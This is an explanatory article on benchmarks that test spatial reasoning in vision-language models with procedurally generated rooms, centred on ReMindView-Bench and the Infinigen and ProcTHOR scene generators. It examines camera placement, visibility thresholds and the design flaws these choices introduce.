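# Evaluating spatial reasoning in vision-language models with procedurally generated indoor 3D scenes

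## What these benchmarks test and why the rooms are generated

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. To test whether a VLM understands how a space is laid out, researchers often use furnished rooms that exist only in a computer. One program builds the room, another turns it into pictures, and the model answers questions about where things are. The software records every object's position, so it can also compute the right answers.

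A typical item shows a living room with a sofa, a TV stand across from it, a floor lamp, a window and a bookcase. Four cameras, placed around the sofa and pointed at it, take one picture each. The question is which object is behind you if you stand at the sofa and face the same way it does. The answer is the bookcase. This room is invented, but the wording of the question follows a template from ReMindView-Bench, a benchmark that Xue, Liu and colleagues presented in *Reasoning Path and Latent State Analysis for Multi-view Visual Spatial Reasoning* (2025).

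The model gets the four pictures, the question and a short list of lettered options, but no floor plan or coordinates. In ReMindView-Bench, the instructions also list four numbered steps for the model to follow: describe each picture, work out how the pictures relate, reason about the question, and give only its choice. A program compares that choice with the stored answer, so scoring needs no human judgement.

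### Directions, distances and reference frames

Relative direction is where something lies from a given position and heading. For someone sitting on the sofa, the lamp is to the right, the window to the left and the bookcase behind. ReMindView-Bench uses eight horizontal directions: front, behind, left, right and the four diagonals. Relative distance is which of several things is nearer to or farther from a given point, for example whether the lamp or the TV stand is nearer to the sofa. A distance question needs a position but no heading, because turning on the spot doesn't change how far away things are.

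"Left" only has a meaning within a reference frame, the position and heading from which left, right, front and behind are defined. A camera-centred frame uses the camera's heading, so in the picture taken from beside the TV stand, facing the sofa, the lamp is to the left of the sofa. An object-centred frame uses the direction the sofa itself faces, which puts the lamp to its right. A room-centred frame uses something fixed, such as a wall or a compass bearing, so the lamp is east of the sofa from any viewpoint.

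All of these descriptions are true of the same lamp, and benchmarks have not always treated the same one as correct. Du, Wu and colleagues (2024) objected in *EmbSpatial-Bench* that earlier tests tended to describe relations from the position of a subject inside the picture. They defined all their relations from the viewer's position, because a robot acts from where it stands. The same answer about the same picture could therefore be right on one test and wrong on another. ReMindView-Bench deals with this by stating the viewpoint in its direction questions, which either name a picture or place the reader at an object. None of its 22 question templates uses a room-centred direction.

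Perspective-taking means answering from a position or heading other than that of the camera that took the picture. *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks a robot for the mug on "my right", where the robot has to use the person's right instead of its own. In the living room, the difficulty depends on where the camera is. A camera behind the sofa faces the same way as someone sitting on it, so the lamp is on the right in both the picture and the answer. From beside the TV stand, left and right are reversed. From the wall beyond the lamp, the lamp is in the foreground, and answering "right" requires rotating the scene a quarter turn.

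A sofa has an obvious front, but the published examples in *ReMindView-Bench Dataset* also put the reader in the place of a microwave and a small kitchen cabinet. The benchmark's label for perspective-taking is also wider than the definition above. It covers which object is closest to you when you stand at the lamp, but not which object is closest to the lamp, although the geometry is the same. The label therefore marks a real change of viewpoint for direction questions, but only a difference in wording for distance questions.

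A cross-frame question involves objects that do not all appear in one image, so a model must combine views. ("Frame" here means an image, not a reference frame.) Suppose the lamp appears only in the first image and the bookcase only in the third. To locate the bookcase relative to the lamp, a model needs something that connects the two images, such as the sofa, which appears in both.

### The human research behind the design

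Psychologists studied these abilities in people long before anyone tested them in models, and Xue and colleagues used that work to choose much of what they vary.

For perspective-taking, they cite a classic experiment on mental rotation. *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971) showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings of rigid arms, each made of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed objects that differed only by a rotation, and the other half showed mirror images, which no rotation could make match. The time subjects took to recognise a matching pair rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°, a rate of roughly 60° per second. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation in the plane of the paper. The subjects said they had imagined turning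 one object until it lined up with the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records later objections to that reading, including that people may compare the objects part by part instead of turning a whole image.

This experiment is only loosely connected to the benchmark. Shepard and Metzler's subjects rotated an object in their minds, while a perspective-taking question requires imagining oneself somewhere else. Tversky (2005), in *Visuospatial Reasoning*, cites evidence from response times that these are separate operations, although some researchers hold that one mechanism serves both. The measures also differ. A benchmark counts errors, but only 3.2 percent of the answers in the 1971 experiment were wrong, and its finding was about how long the correct ones took.

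A question has to state its reference frame because people can interpret the same spatial instruction in different frames. Levinson (1996), in *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, distinguished relative, intrinsic and absolute frames, which correspond roughly to the camera-centred, object-centred and room-centred frames above. English speakers rely on the first two. Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, in the Mexican community of Tenejapa have no expressions for "to the left" or "in front of the tree". They use "uphill" (about south) and "downhill" (about north), even for two cups on a table. In one experiment, Levinson asked Dutch and Tzeltal speakers to memorise a row of three model animals, turn 180° to face a second table and remake the row as it was. Of the Dutch speakers, 95 percent consistently kept the animals heading to the same side of their own bodies, while 75 percent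 of the Tzeltal speakers consistently kept the compass bearing, which reversed left and right.

Xue and colleagues cite Levinson's later book *Space in Language and Cognition* for their division of questions into direction and distance, but his distinction between frames of reference is more relevant to their perspective-taking factor.

Xue and colleagues justify using several types of room by citing Tversky for the idea that people remember a layout more by the kind of room it is than by coordinates. The same chapter, *Functional Significance of Visuospatial Representations*, describes experiments that bear on direction questions. People read a story that placed them in a setting such as a hotel lobby or a barn, with an object on each of the six sides of the body, and then had to recall which object lay in a given direction. They were fastest for objects at the head and feet, slower for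 front and back, and slowest for left and right. Tversky's explanation is that gravity marks out the vertical axis and the body's front differs plainly from its back, whereas little distinguishes left from right. ReMindView-Bench leaves out up and down, the axis that upright people find easiest, and keeps the other two.

Two more of the benchmark's factors also come from research on people. Xue and colleagues recorded how many objects are visible because studies of working memory found that people reason less well about space as the number of objects grows. They controlled the distance between camera and object because studies found that people do better with larger separations.

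### Photographs, scans and generated rooms

To learn which of these factors causes a model's errors, a researcher has to change one while keeping the others fixed, which is hard to do with real rooms.

Photographs are realistic but come without a record of where things are in three dimensions. Li and colleagues took some of their images from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For questions about where something is from the viewpoint of a person in the picture, they labelled 864 items by hand because automatic methods were not accurate enough.

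Scanned rooms solve part of the problem. ScanNet, for example, is a dataset of real interiors reconstructed in 3D with labelled objects, so a program can compute answers from the coordinates. However, *ReSTI* (2026) points out that mistakes in source annotations cause mistakes in a benchmark's answers, and *ReVSI* (2026) reports wrong names, sizes and positions in the scan annotations behind VSI-Bench, a widely used video test. A finished scan is also fixed, so nobody can remove a lamp from it, leave everything else in place and film the room again.

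Procedural generation builds scenes by running a program with rules and random choices, so a researcher can change one feature of a scene and keep the rest fixed. Wang, Xue and Gao (2025), whose system *InfiniBench* generates such tests from written descriptions, argue that real-world datasets are photorealistic but costly to extend and impossible to adjust by setting parameters. They give the example of adding irrelevant objects to see whether clutter affects a model's answers. The objects in the question stay the same, so if accuracy falls, clutter is the likely cause. Photographs of a tidy room and an untidy one would also differ in furniture, lighting and camera angle. The method goes back to tests such as CLEVR, which in 2017 used rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders.

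The drawback of generating rooms is a loss of realism. Wang and colleagues concede that early generated scenes looked artificial and did not reflect the practical and aesthetic reasons people arrange rooms as they do. Newer generators produce more realistic rooms, but these still contain only what the generator's rules and stock of objects allow.

Exact positions also don't guarantee a sensible question. The question in the sample row of *ReMindView-Bench Dataset* is which object is closest to a shell, and the shell itself is one of the three options, so a model can rule out that option without looking at the pictures.

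### ReMindView-Bench

Xue and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University released ReMindView-Bench in December 2025. They chose sets of still images because, in their view, single images and videos make spatial reasoning harder to isolate. A single image hides objects behind other objects, and a video also requires tracking motion and remembering the order of events.

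The benchmark has 100 rooms containing 444 distinct objects. For each of five room types, ten rooms are sparsely furnished and ten densely. The rooms yield 6,977 image sets, about 70 per room, and 50,000 multiple-choice questions, about seven per image set. Just over half of the questions have four options, and the rest have two or three. Xue and colleagues classify every item by four image factors and four question factors.

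| Side | Factor | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Room type | Living room, bedroom, dining room, kitchen, bathroom |
| Image | Viewpoint pattern | Object-centric views (from around one object, looking in at it) or view-centric views (from one spot, turning outwards in steps) |
| Image | Distance | Graded levels from near to far between the camera and the target object |
| Image | Visible objects | Number across all pictures in the set; most single pictures show three to nine |
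| Question | Query type | Relative direction (31,624 questions) or relative distance (18,376) |
| Question | Relation type | Camera and object (20,000), two objects (20,000) or two camera positions (10,000) |
| Question | Perspective-taking | From the camera's viewpoint (18,750) or from another one (21,250) |
| Question | Cross-frame | All objects in one picture (9,356) or spread over several (40,644) |

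The two perspective-taking counts add up to 40,000 because questions about two camera positions have no perspective label. Those questions occur only with object-centric views. In a view-centric set, all four pictures come from the same spot, and the model's instructions already include how far the camera turned between them.

The software can change one thing in a room while holding the rest constant, but in the finished set of questions, the share about direction varies with the type of relation. Direction questions make up 73 percent of the questions about two objects, 60 percent of those about a camera and an object, and half of those about two camera positions. A model that finds directions harder than distances will therefore do worse on questions about two objects, even if relations between objects give it no particular trouble. A fair comparison of relation types has to look at direction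 and distance separately.

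## How the rooms are generated

Xue and colleagues made the rooms of ReMindView-Bench with Infinigen Indoors, an open-source program that runs in the 3D graphics software Blender. A user writes rules for what a good room is like, and the program searches for an arrangement that follows them as closely as possible (Raistrick, Mei and colleagues, 2024). InfiniBench also builds on Infinigen Indoors. In *MV-STRIDE*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it alongside scans of real rooms to produce training questions about several views.

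### Floor plan, rules and objects

Infinigen first builds a diagram of which rooms a house has and which of them connect. It starts with a living room and adds other rooms at random, with fixed probabilities. On the ground floor, a living room gets a dining room with probability 0.8 and a bathroom with probability 0.4, and every dining room gets a kitchen. The program then draws an outline for the house, cuts it into blocks and assigns the blocks to rooms, so that rooms with a door between them share a wall.

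This first plan is usually clumsy, so the program improves it by pushing stretches of wall in or out and by swapping blocks between neighbouring rooms. It judges each change by twelve measures, which, for example, favour rooms of a typical size and penalise narrow passages and walls with many corners. The program adds doors, windows and floor coverings last. Xue and colleagues used this part of the program with its default settings.

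The user writes the rules for the furniture in a small language based on Python. A room must satisfy the hard constraints, and score terms rate how good it is. In the example rules that Raistrick and colleagues published, a dining room must have exactly one dining table and four chairs. The room scores higher if the table is away from the walls and the chairs face it and are placed symmetrically. The example set has 105 rules, 30 of which apply to every kind of room.

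The program checks each rule with arithmetic on positions and angles. To check whether a chair faces a table, it takes the angle θ between the chair's front and the direction pointing straight into the nearest edge of the table, and computes a penalty of (1 − cos θ)/2. The penalty is 0 if the chair faces the table, 0.5 if it is turned sideways and 1 if it faces directly away. Other terms measure distance, symmetry, free floor space and how much one object blocks access to another.

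Rules also specify what an object rests on or stands against. A sofa can be "stable against" the floor with no gap and a wall with a 10 cm gap. The "stable against" relation forbids any overhang, so a painting cannot stick out past the end of its wall. A looser relation, "supported by", allows a cup to stick out over the edge of a table as long as it would not fall off.

Infinigen builds every object from scratch instead of taking finished furniture from a library. Each type of object has a short program whose parameters are set at random. Raistrick and colleagues wrote 79 such programs for objects and 30 for materials. The one for chairs can vary the depth of the seat, the length of the legs, the shape of the back and whether there are arms. The search can therefore change the furniture as well as move it, for example by replacing a table with a shorter one that fits the room. The program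 also records which side of an object is its front, which is needed to compute what lies to the left of the sofa, as seen from the sofa.

### How the solver arranges the furniture

A room has far too many possible arrangements for a computer to check them all, so Infinigen uses a search method called simulated annealing. It starts with an empty room and makes random changes, keeping or undoing each one depending on how it affects a number called the loss. A lower loss means that the room follows the rules better.

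The solver always keeps a change that lowers the loss. It keeps a change that raises the loss with probability

p = exp((old loss − new loss) / T)

where T is the "temperature", which falls exponentially from 0.25 to 0.001 during the run. Suppose the solver shifts an armchair and the loss rises from 2.0 to 2.1. At the start of the run, p = exp(−0.1 / 0.25) = exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, so the solver keeps the worse position two times out of three. The table shows how this changes as the temperature falls.

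| Point in the run | Temperature | Chance of keeping a change that raises the loss by 0.1 | Chance for a rise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 67% | 96% |
| Halfway | 0.016 | 0.2% | 53% |
| End | 0.001 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

Accepting worse positions early helps because good arrangements are often separated by bad ones. A sofa on the wrong wall may have to pass through several poor positions to reach a better one, and a solver that accepted only improvements would leave it there. By the end of the run, the solver accepts almost only improvements.

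The changes are either discrete or continuous. Discrete moves add an object, delete one, resample one (rebuild it with new dimensions) or assign it to a different wall or surface. Continuous moves shift or rotate an object slightly. Discrete moves are more common early in the run, when the room is empty and adding a bed improves it more than shifting a lamp. Continuous moves become more common than discrete ones as the room fills up, and they get smaller as the temperature falls.

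An object can move only in ways that respect its relations, so a bookcase that belongs against a wall can only slide along that wall. After every move, the solver checks whether the object collides with another or breaks one of its relations. If so, it undoes the move, even if the move lowered the loss. As a result, finished rooms contain few overlapping or floating objects.

The solver also works in a fixed order, settling the floor plan first and then going through each room three times to place large, medium and then small objects. A cup's position depends on the table's far more than the reverse, so this order greatly reduces the search. Raistrick and colleagues admit that the procedure is "not optimal in any sense" and offer it as a baseline for others to improve.

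Running the solver longer produces fuller rooms. In tests on 20 random scenes, 5,000 steps took 38 minutes on average and produced 29 objects per scene. With about 100 minutes, the same solver placed 50 objects and raised its average score from 81 to 115. A single room can take less time, and *Sceniris* (2025), which presents a faster generator, reports up to 10 minutes for an Infinigen living room. At 10 minutes per room, 100 rooms would take about 17 hours on one machine, which is practical for a benchmark but slow for anyone who needs many thousands of rooms.

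### ProcTHOR: furnishing from a library

Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) needed many rooms to train simulated robots. Their generator, *ProcTHOR*, produced 10,000 houses of one to ten rooms in an hour on a workstation with four graphics processors. It is fast partly because it takes furniture from a library of 1,633 ready-made objects of 108 types, and partly because it places each piece once instead of searching for the best arrangement.

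To furnish a room, ProcTHOR divides the free floor into rectangles and picks one, usually the largest. It then chooses an object that fits there and suits both the room type and the spot. A fridge can go in a corner or along a wall of a kitchen, but not in the middle. The program places objects at the edge of a room with their backs to the wall. It subtracts the object's footprint from the free floor, along with some space for walking, and repeats the process, seven times in most rooms. It then adds paintings, windows and small objects on surfaces.

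Some furniture belongs together, so Deitke and colleagues defined 18 groups, such as a dining table with four chairs, each of which ProcTHOR places as a unit. If the chosen table is larger than usual, ProcTHOR moves the chairs outwards to fit.

Raistrick and colleagues compared the two generators by showing pairs of images to people recruited online. Only 5.6 percent of the judgements favoured ProcTHOR's layout over Infinigen's. People saw obvious errors, such as floating or overlapping furniture, in 25 percent of ProcTHOR's images and 17.5 percent of Infinigen's, so Infinigen's checks miss some errors that people notice. Each generator used its own renderer, however, and Raistrick and colleagues caution that better lighting and better-looking objects may have influenced the realism ratings.

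### The settings in ReMindView-Bench

Xue and colleagues generated ten sparse and ten dense rooms for each room type by changing only two of Infinigen's settings.

| Setting | Sparse rooms | Dense rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Object density | 0–0.3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Probability of medium and small objects on, against or inside large ones | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Maximum number of solver steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Each type of room also has its own rules. Kitchen rules keep appliances together and the floor in front of doors clear, bathroom rules keep space around the sink and toilet, and living room rules group the seats.

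The two settings change together, so a dense room has both more furniture and more small objects on it. If a model does worse in dense rooms, comparing them with sparse rooms cannot identify which of the two is the cause. Xue and colleagues also report 50 unique sparse rooms and 50 unique dense ones, rather than the same 50 rooms furnished twice, so room shape and furniture choice vary along with the clutter.

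The density values are also settings rather than measurements of the finished rooms. To save time, Xue and colleagues capped the solver at 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number used in the speed tests above. Since longer runs produce fuller rooms, some of the dense rooms may contain fewer objects than their settings call for. After a room is finished, the software counts the objects visible in each set of pictures. This count is therefore a better measure of clutter than the density label.

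### Why crowded rooms fail, and what InfiniBench changes

Infinigen places large furniture first, which saves a lot of searching but causes problems when a room has to hold many objects. In a small dining room that needs a table and ten chairs, for example, the solver may place the table half a metre from a wall before there are any chairs. No chairs will then fit on that side, and because the table can no longer move, the solver can only leave chairs out.

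Wang and colleagues solved this in InfiniBench with movable clusters. A cluster is a large object together with the smaller ones that stand on it or against it, such as a table and its chairs. The solver can still move each object separately, but it can also shift the whole cluster, rotate it around the centre of the large object, or rebuild the large object in a different size and adjust the others to match. If any part of the cluster then hits something, the solver undoes the move. In the dining room, the solver can now move the table away from the wall together with the chairs already placed at it, which frees space for the rest.

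Writing Infinigen's rules takes expertise, so InfiniBench's second change is to let the user describe a room in ordinary words. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then turns the description into Infinigen's rule language. The model gets a list of the available functions and objects, and worked examples such as the standard rules for dining rooms and bathrooms.

Rules written in this way can be impossible to satisfy. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bedroom with three monitors, where the language model might write rules that put all three on one ordinary desk. The solver tries to satisfy the rules for a fixed number of steps, then returns an error report with a list of the rules it could not satisfy and a labelled map of the room from above. If the report shows that only one monitor fitted, the language model can infer that the desk is too small and rewrite the rules to require a larger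 one. The solver then tries again. Once the rules work, the solver can generate many different rooms from them without using the language model again.

Wang and colleagues compared InfiniBench with Infinigen's original solver and with three tools that rely on a language model for the layout: LayoutGPT, I-Design and Holodeck. All of them used Infinigen's objects. These are the results for scenes with a large number of objects:

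| System | Prompt fidelity | Colliding pairs of objects | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniBench | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.81 |
| Infinigen | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| LayoutGPT | 0.93 | 13.5 | 0.67 |
| I-Design | 0.90 | 10.3 | 0.61 |
| Holodeck | 0.88 | 9.4 | 0.71 |

Prompt fidelity measures how closely the number of objects and the share of space they occupy match the request. Infinigen's low score therefore means it left objects out, while the language-model tools included most of them but let them overlap. Collisions are a serious fault in a benchmark because the answer to "which object is to the left of the lamp?" means little if the lamp overlaps a cupboard. The pattern was the same when the request was for a high share of occupied space instead of many objects, with a fidelity of 0.91 for InfiniBench and 0.49 for Infinigen.

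The improvement is mainly in quantity. The fidelity score doesn't measure whether chairs face a table, and GPT-5 rated InfiniBench's rooms only slightly more realistic than Infinigen's.

These results are also relevant to ReMindView-Bench, which comes from the same research group but uses Infinigen's original solver. If that solver leaves out objects when a request is demanding, the benchmark's dense rooms are probably less crowded than Xue and colleagues intended.

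Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately to see which matters more. Rewriting the rules alone raised fidelity from 0.64 to 0.71, and movable clusters alone raised it to 0.68. Together they raised it to 0.92, a gain of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for the two separate gains combined. This is probably because each change removes an obstacle that the other leaves in place. Better rules help little if the solver cannot make room for the chairs, and a more flexible solver still cannot fit three monitors on a small desk. Repeated rewriting also made a large difference. Fidelity was 0.68 after one round, 0.86 after three and 0.92 after five, and five more rounds added nothing.

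InfiniBench's fidelity score of 0.92 here does not match the 0.98 in the main comparison. Both tables give Infinigen the same fidelity and realism, so they probably describe the same test, although Infinigen's collision count is 0.2 in the main table and 0.0 in the other. Wang and colleagues do not explain the differences. Both fidelity scores for InfiniBench are far above 0.64, but the 0.06 gap between them is a reason to be cautious about small differences between systems. At 0.92, InfiniBench would be level with LayoutGPT in fidelity, and its advantage over the language-model tools would be in avoiding collisions.

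Newer language-model tools have the same weakness. In *SceneBloom*, Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) generated 50 scenes each with Holodeck and two later systems, SceneWeaver and SAGE, and found collisions in 78 to 82 percent of them. Scenes from their own system had no collisions. It uses an image generator to propose how a group of furniture should look, then a geometric program to find positions that fit. Like InfiniBench, it leaves the exact positions to conventional software.

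### What the rules leave out

Infinigen's rules favor tidy rooms by raising the loss when, for example, a chair is at an angle to the table or a box is in front of a wardrobe. The solver also gives each new object a heading that is a multiple of 90 degrees and turns it only slightly afterwards, while other loss terms line furniture up with the walls. As a result, most furniture probably faces one of four directions. If so, questions that place the reader at an object will seldom involve an in-between heading, such as that of an armchair turned 30 degrees towards a window.

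The rules also make rooms predictable. One rule is that sofas face the television, so a model could often guess what is in front of the sofa without looking at the pictures.

Odd layouts are rare for a similar reason. The floor-plan measures penalise the narrow passages and irregular walls that are common in old or converted buildings. The rule language has terms for distance, alignment, symmetry and access, but none for wear from years of use.

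A generator can produce only the kinds of mess that someone has programmed. ProcTHOR, for example, has tidy and untidy beds, and it randomly sets how cluttered the surfaces are in each house. The range of objects is also limited, because an unusual object appears in Infinigen only if someone has written a program for it. Infinigen's published list, which is incomplete, includes fridges, bathtubs, chopsticks, balloons and an aquarium, but no toys, bicycles or musical instruments.

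Other researchers who build synthetic rooms have noticed the same shortcomings. *Room Envelopes* (2025) states that procedural layouts often lack the natural arrangements of spaces that people design, and *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) criticises current methods for producing sparsely furnished rooms without dense clutter.

For *LIVIN*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 30 lived-in homes in 3D, including everyday belongings, and counted an average of 40 objects per room, or 3.7 per square metre. ProcTHOR's generated rooms average 18 objects, or 0.8 per square metre. Thirty homes are a small sample, and part of the difference may come from how thoroughly each project counts small objects, but counting alone is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold gap in density.

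Generated rooms differ from real ones in arrangement as well as in the number of objects. Liu and colleagues measured the difference in which objects the rooms contain and how these are placed around the main furniture. Real rooms held out for comparison scored close to zero, while the four generators scored between 0.13 and 0.25. Neither study tested Infinigen, so the size of its gap is unknown. Movable clusters would narrow the gap in quantity by letting the solver fit more objects into a room, but the solver would still draw them from the same stock and place them by the same rules.

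## Where the cameras go and what counts as visible

Camera positions determine which objects a model can use and how hard those objects are to relate to one another. For ReMindView-Bench, Xue and colleagues choose a target object in a room and render four images with viewing directions 90° apart. They repeat this for both camera patterns and at several distances from the target.

### Two ways to arrange four pictures

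The table shows both patterns in the living room described earlier: object-centric (looking in at the target) and view-centric (turning outwards from one spot). The sofa faces north towards the TV stand, with the lamp to its east, the window to its west and the bookcase to its south. The sofa is the target of the object-centric set. The view-centric camera stands just in front of the sofa and first faces its target, the TV stand.

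| Picture | Object-centric set | View-centric set |
|---|---|---|
| First | From the south: the back of the sofa, with the TV stand beyond it | Facing north: the TV stand |
| Second | From the east: the lamp, then the sofa, with the window beyond it | Facing west: the window |
| Third | From the north: the front of the sofa, with the bookcase behind it | Facing south: the sofa and the bookcase |
| Fourth | From the west: the sofa, with the lamp beyond it | Facing east: the lamp |

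The sofa appears in all four object-centric pictures, so a model can use it to work out where each camera stood. If one picture shows the front of the sofa and another shows its back, the cameras were on opposite sides. The view-centric pictures have nothing in common, so a model can't tell from the picture of the lamp whether the window is on the opposite wall or the next one. Xue and colleagues therefore state in the instructions that, relative to the first picture, the second is turned 90° counter-clockwise, the third 180°, and the fourth 90° clockwise.

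The two conditions therefore differ in more than viewpoint. With object-centric pictures, a model has to work out the camera positions and recognise the same object from different sides. With view-centric pictures, each object appears in at most one picture, and in the second of the four numbered steps the model only has to repeat the turns it has just read. Nearly all models scored higher on object-centric sets, and any of these differences could have contributed.

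The view-centric instructions also contain a mistake. Their worked example has a chair in front of a table in one picture and to the right of the table in the next, which makes no sense if the pictures don't overlap. The example comes almost word for word from the object-centric instructions, where it makes sense. It could mislead a model about how the pictures relate, but only in the view-centric condition.

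Object-centric sets have a different weakness. Four cameras spaced evenly around an object form a square, so the camera farthest from any one of them is always the one opposite. *ReMindView-Bench Dataset* includes a sample question about which picture was taken farther from the position of picture 1, and the answer is picture 3. If the pictures are always numbered in order around the object, a model could answer such questions from the numbers alone.

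Other researchers treat overlap as a quantity they can vary. *Token Warping Helps MLLMs Look from Nearby Viewpoints* (2026) uses pairs of pictures from ScanNet's scanned rooms and defines overlap as the number of surface points visible in both pictures divided by the number visible in at least one. If each picture shows 1,000 points and 200 of them appear in both, the overlap is 200/1,800, or 11 percent. The test samples pairs about equally from bands of overlap that range from roughly 5 to 35 percent. A researcher could use such pairs to check whether accuracy rises as pictures share more of the room. ReMindView-Bench only lets researchers compare pictures that share a target with pictures that share nothing.

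### How far away the cameras stand

One metre is close to a bed but a long way from a cup, so Xue and colleagues scale the distance to the target:

d(n) = [n(α − 1.5) + 1.5]D

Here D is the diagonal of the object's footprint, and α is the square root of room size divided by object size. The variable n runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives eleven distance levels, numbered 0 to 10, although the paper's main text mentions ten. The distance is 1.5D at level 0, which keeps the camera clear of the object, and αD at level 10.

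Xue and colleagues do not define "size". It most naturally means floor area, because the square root of a ratio of areas is a ratio of lengths. A table of 0.6 by 0.8 m has a diagonal of 1.0 m and an area of 0.48 m². With floor area as the size, a room of 24 m² gives α = √(24/0.48) = √50, or about 7.07, and each level adds about 0.56 m.

Suppose the room measures 4 by 6 m, so its diagonal is 7.2 m. The next table shows which levels would fit, assuming distances are measured along the floor and no other furniture is in the way.

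| Level | Distance | Four cameras around the table | One camera, table in the middle | One camera, table in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 m | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 2 | 2.6 m | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 3 | 3.2 m | Too far | Fits | Fits |
| 5 | 4.3 m | Too far | Too far | Fits |
| 9 | 6.5 m | Too far | Too far | Barely fits |
| 10 | 7.1 m | Too far | Too far | Too far |

Four cameras need the most space because they form a square with the table at its centre. The largest square that fits in this room has sides of 4 m, so its corners are only 2.8 m from the centre.

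A larger room doesn't help, because α grows with room size. With the cameras at their prescribed positions, no rectangular room can hold a complete object-centric set at level 5 or above, whatever the size of the target. Large furniture needs a large room even at level 0. A 2.0 by 0.9 m sofa has a diagonal of 2.2 m, so the cameras stand 3.3 m away and the room has to be at least 4.7 m wide in both directions. If the sofa is against a wall, no camera fits behind it.

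Xue and colleagues nevertheless report similar numbers of samples at most levels, with slightly more at the far end. This may be because view-centric sets supply most of the samples at the far levels. If so, comparing near and far pictures would also mean comparing the two camera patterns.

"Size" could also mean a length. With diagonals instead of areas, α for the table would be √(7.2/1.0), or about 2.7. The levels would then run from 1.5 to 2.7 m, and all of them would fit, but the "far" pictures would be less than twice as far from the table as the near ones. A change in accuracy between levels is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning of "size" is right.

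The level also describes the camera's distance to the target, an object the question may not mention. For the question about a shell in *ReMindView-Bench Dataset*, the target is a mattress, and the shell could be much nearer to the camera than the mattress or much farther away.

Camera height raises a similar problem. Xue and colleagues give a "lifted angle" of 25 to 35° and say that the camera stays close to human eye height. If this is the camera's angle above the target, both can be true only at certain distances. With the camera 1.6 m above the floor and the middle of the table at 0.4 m, the angle is about 30° at level 1 and 25° at level 2, but only 16° at level 5. Keeping it at 30° at level 5 would put the camera at 2.9 m, higher than many ceilings.

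Other benchmarks use the same generators but set up the camera differently. *IDEAL-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can recover the layout of an Infinigen room from one picture. Its camera is between 1.2 and 2.0 m above the floor and points at the centre of the room, with a horizontal field of view of about 94°. *Contextual Observer Grounding* (2026) takes pictures of ProcTHOR houses along the path of a simulated robot, from a height of 0.9 m, with the camera tilted 30° downwards and a field of view of 100°. This setup cuts off anything higher than about 2 m on a wall 3 m away. Four pictures from either camera, taken a quarter turn apart, would overlap slightly at the edges, so they would not meet Xue and colleagues' strict definition of a view-centric set.

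### What counts as visible

A question about a lamp makes sense only if the lamp is in the pictures, so the software needs a rule for what counts as visible. It spreads 1,000 points evenly over each object and casts a ray from the camera to each point. A point is visible if it lies within the camera's view and nothing blocks the ray. An object counts as visible if more than 20 percent of its points are visible.

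A thousand points are enough to judge whether an object counts as visible. If exactly 20 percent of an object's surface is visible, a random sample of that size will usually give a figure between 17.5 and 22.5 percent, so only objects close to the threshold could be misclassified.

The threshold may be stricter than it sounds, because a solid object hides its own back. A closed cupboard 1 m wide, 0.5 m deep and 2 m tall has a total surface of 7 m². A camera at eye height directly in front of it sees only the front, which is 2 m², or 29 percent. If the software treats the hidden back as blocked, the cupboard stops counting as visible once other furniture covers more than 30 percent of its front. Viewed exactly from the side, the cupboard shows only 1 m², or 14 percent, so it would fail the test even if no other object blocked the view.

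The threshold is lenient in another respect, because it measures the visible share of an object, not its apparent size. A glass jar 10 cm wide and 5 m away passes if nothing blocks it, even though it spans only 1 percent of the width of an image with a 90° field of view. A model that fails to find the jar may have trouble with small details rather than with spatial reasoning.

The list of visible objects also affects how the benchmark classifies questions. Suppose one picture shows the whole lamp and 15 percent of the bookcase, while another shows the bookcase clearly. The software treats the bookcase as absent from the first picture, so a question about the two objects can count as cross-frame even though a person could answer it from the first picture alone.

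A cut-off also discards information that the software has already computed. In *VIEW2SPACE*, Ke, Cai and colleagues (2026) cast rays from points on an object towards the camera and use the fraction that are blocked as a difficulty score. They average this score over the pictures and the objects that matter for the question. A sofa 30 percent hidden in one picture and 70 percent hidden in another would score 0.5. With a graded score, a researcher can measure how accuracy changes as objects become harder to see. The score is useful in their benchmark because visibility varies a lot between its viewpoints, which include drone, bird's-eye, fixed surveillance and human-height views.

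### When something blocks the target

ReMindView-Bench applies a stricter condition to the target than to other objects. If something blocks the line of sight to the target, or the camera would overlap with furniture, the software looks for the nearest position with a clear view. For an object-centric camera, it searches within a circle of diameter D centered on the original position. It moves a view-centric camera around the target without changing its distance from the target.

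The object-centric search makes the distance levels less exact. For the table in the example, a camera can move by 0.5 m, while neighbouring levels are only 0.56 m apart, so a camera labelled level 3 can stand almost as close as one at level 2. For the sofa in the same room, a camera can shift by more than two levels. Moving a level 0 camera sideways can also change its direction by about 19°, so the four views are no longer exactly at right angles. The stored answers remain correct because the software computes them from the cameras' actual positions.

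The camera search screens out views in which the target is occluded, so Xue and colleagues do not vary target occlusion. In a crowded dining room, where chairs often stand between the camera and the table, the software looks for a gap between the chairs. Other objects can still be partly hidden, but nobody has set how much or kept it constant between sets. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how accuracy changes as other furniture hides more of the target. Dense rooms are probably also easier than they would be with randomly placed cameras, since every target has to be in clear view.

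Some camera positions presumably yield no usable picture, since the published code, *ReMindView-Bench* (under the research group's account, pittisl), deletes empty or invalid pictures after rendering. The totals also suggest that the benchmark covers only some of the possible sets. If every target had a set at all eleven levels and in both patterns, the 6,977 sets would cover only about three targets per room. Either Xue and colleagues chose few targets, or many combinations of target and distance did not produce a usable set. In the second case, the remaining targets would tend to be objects with open floor around them.

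### A camera that moves through the room

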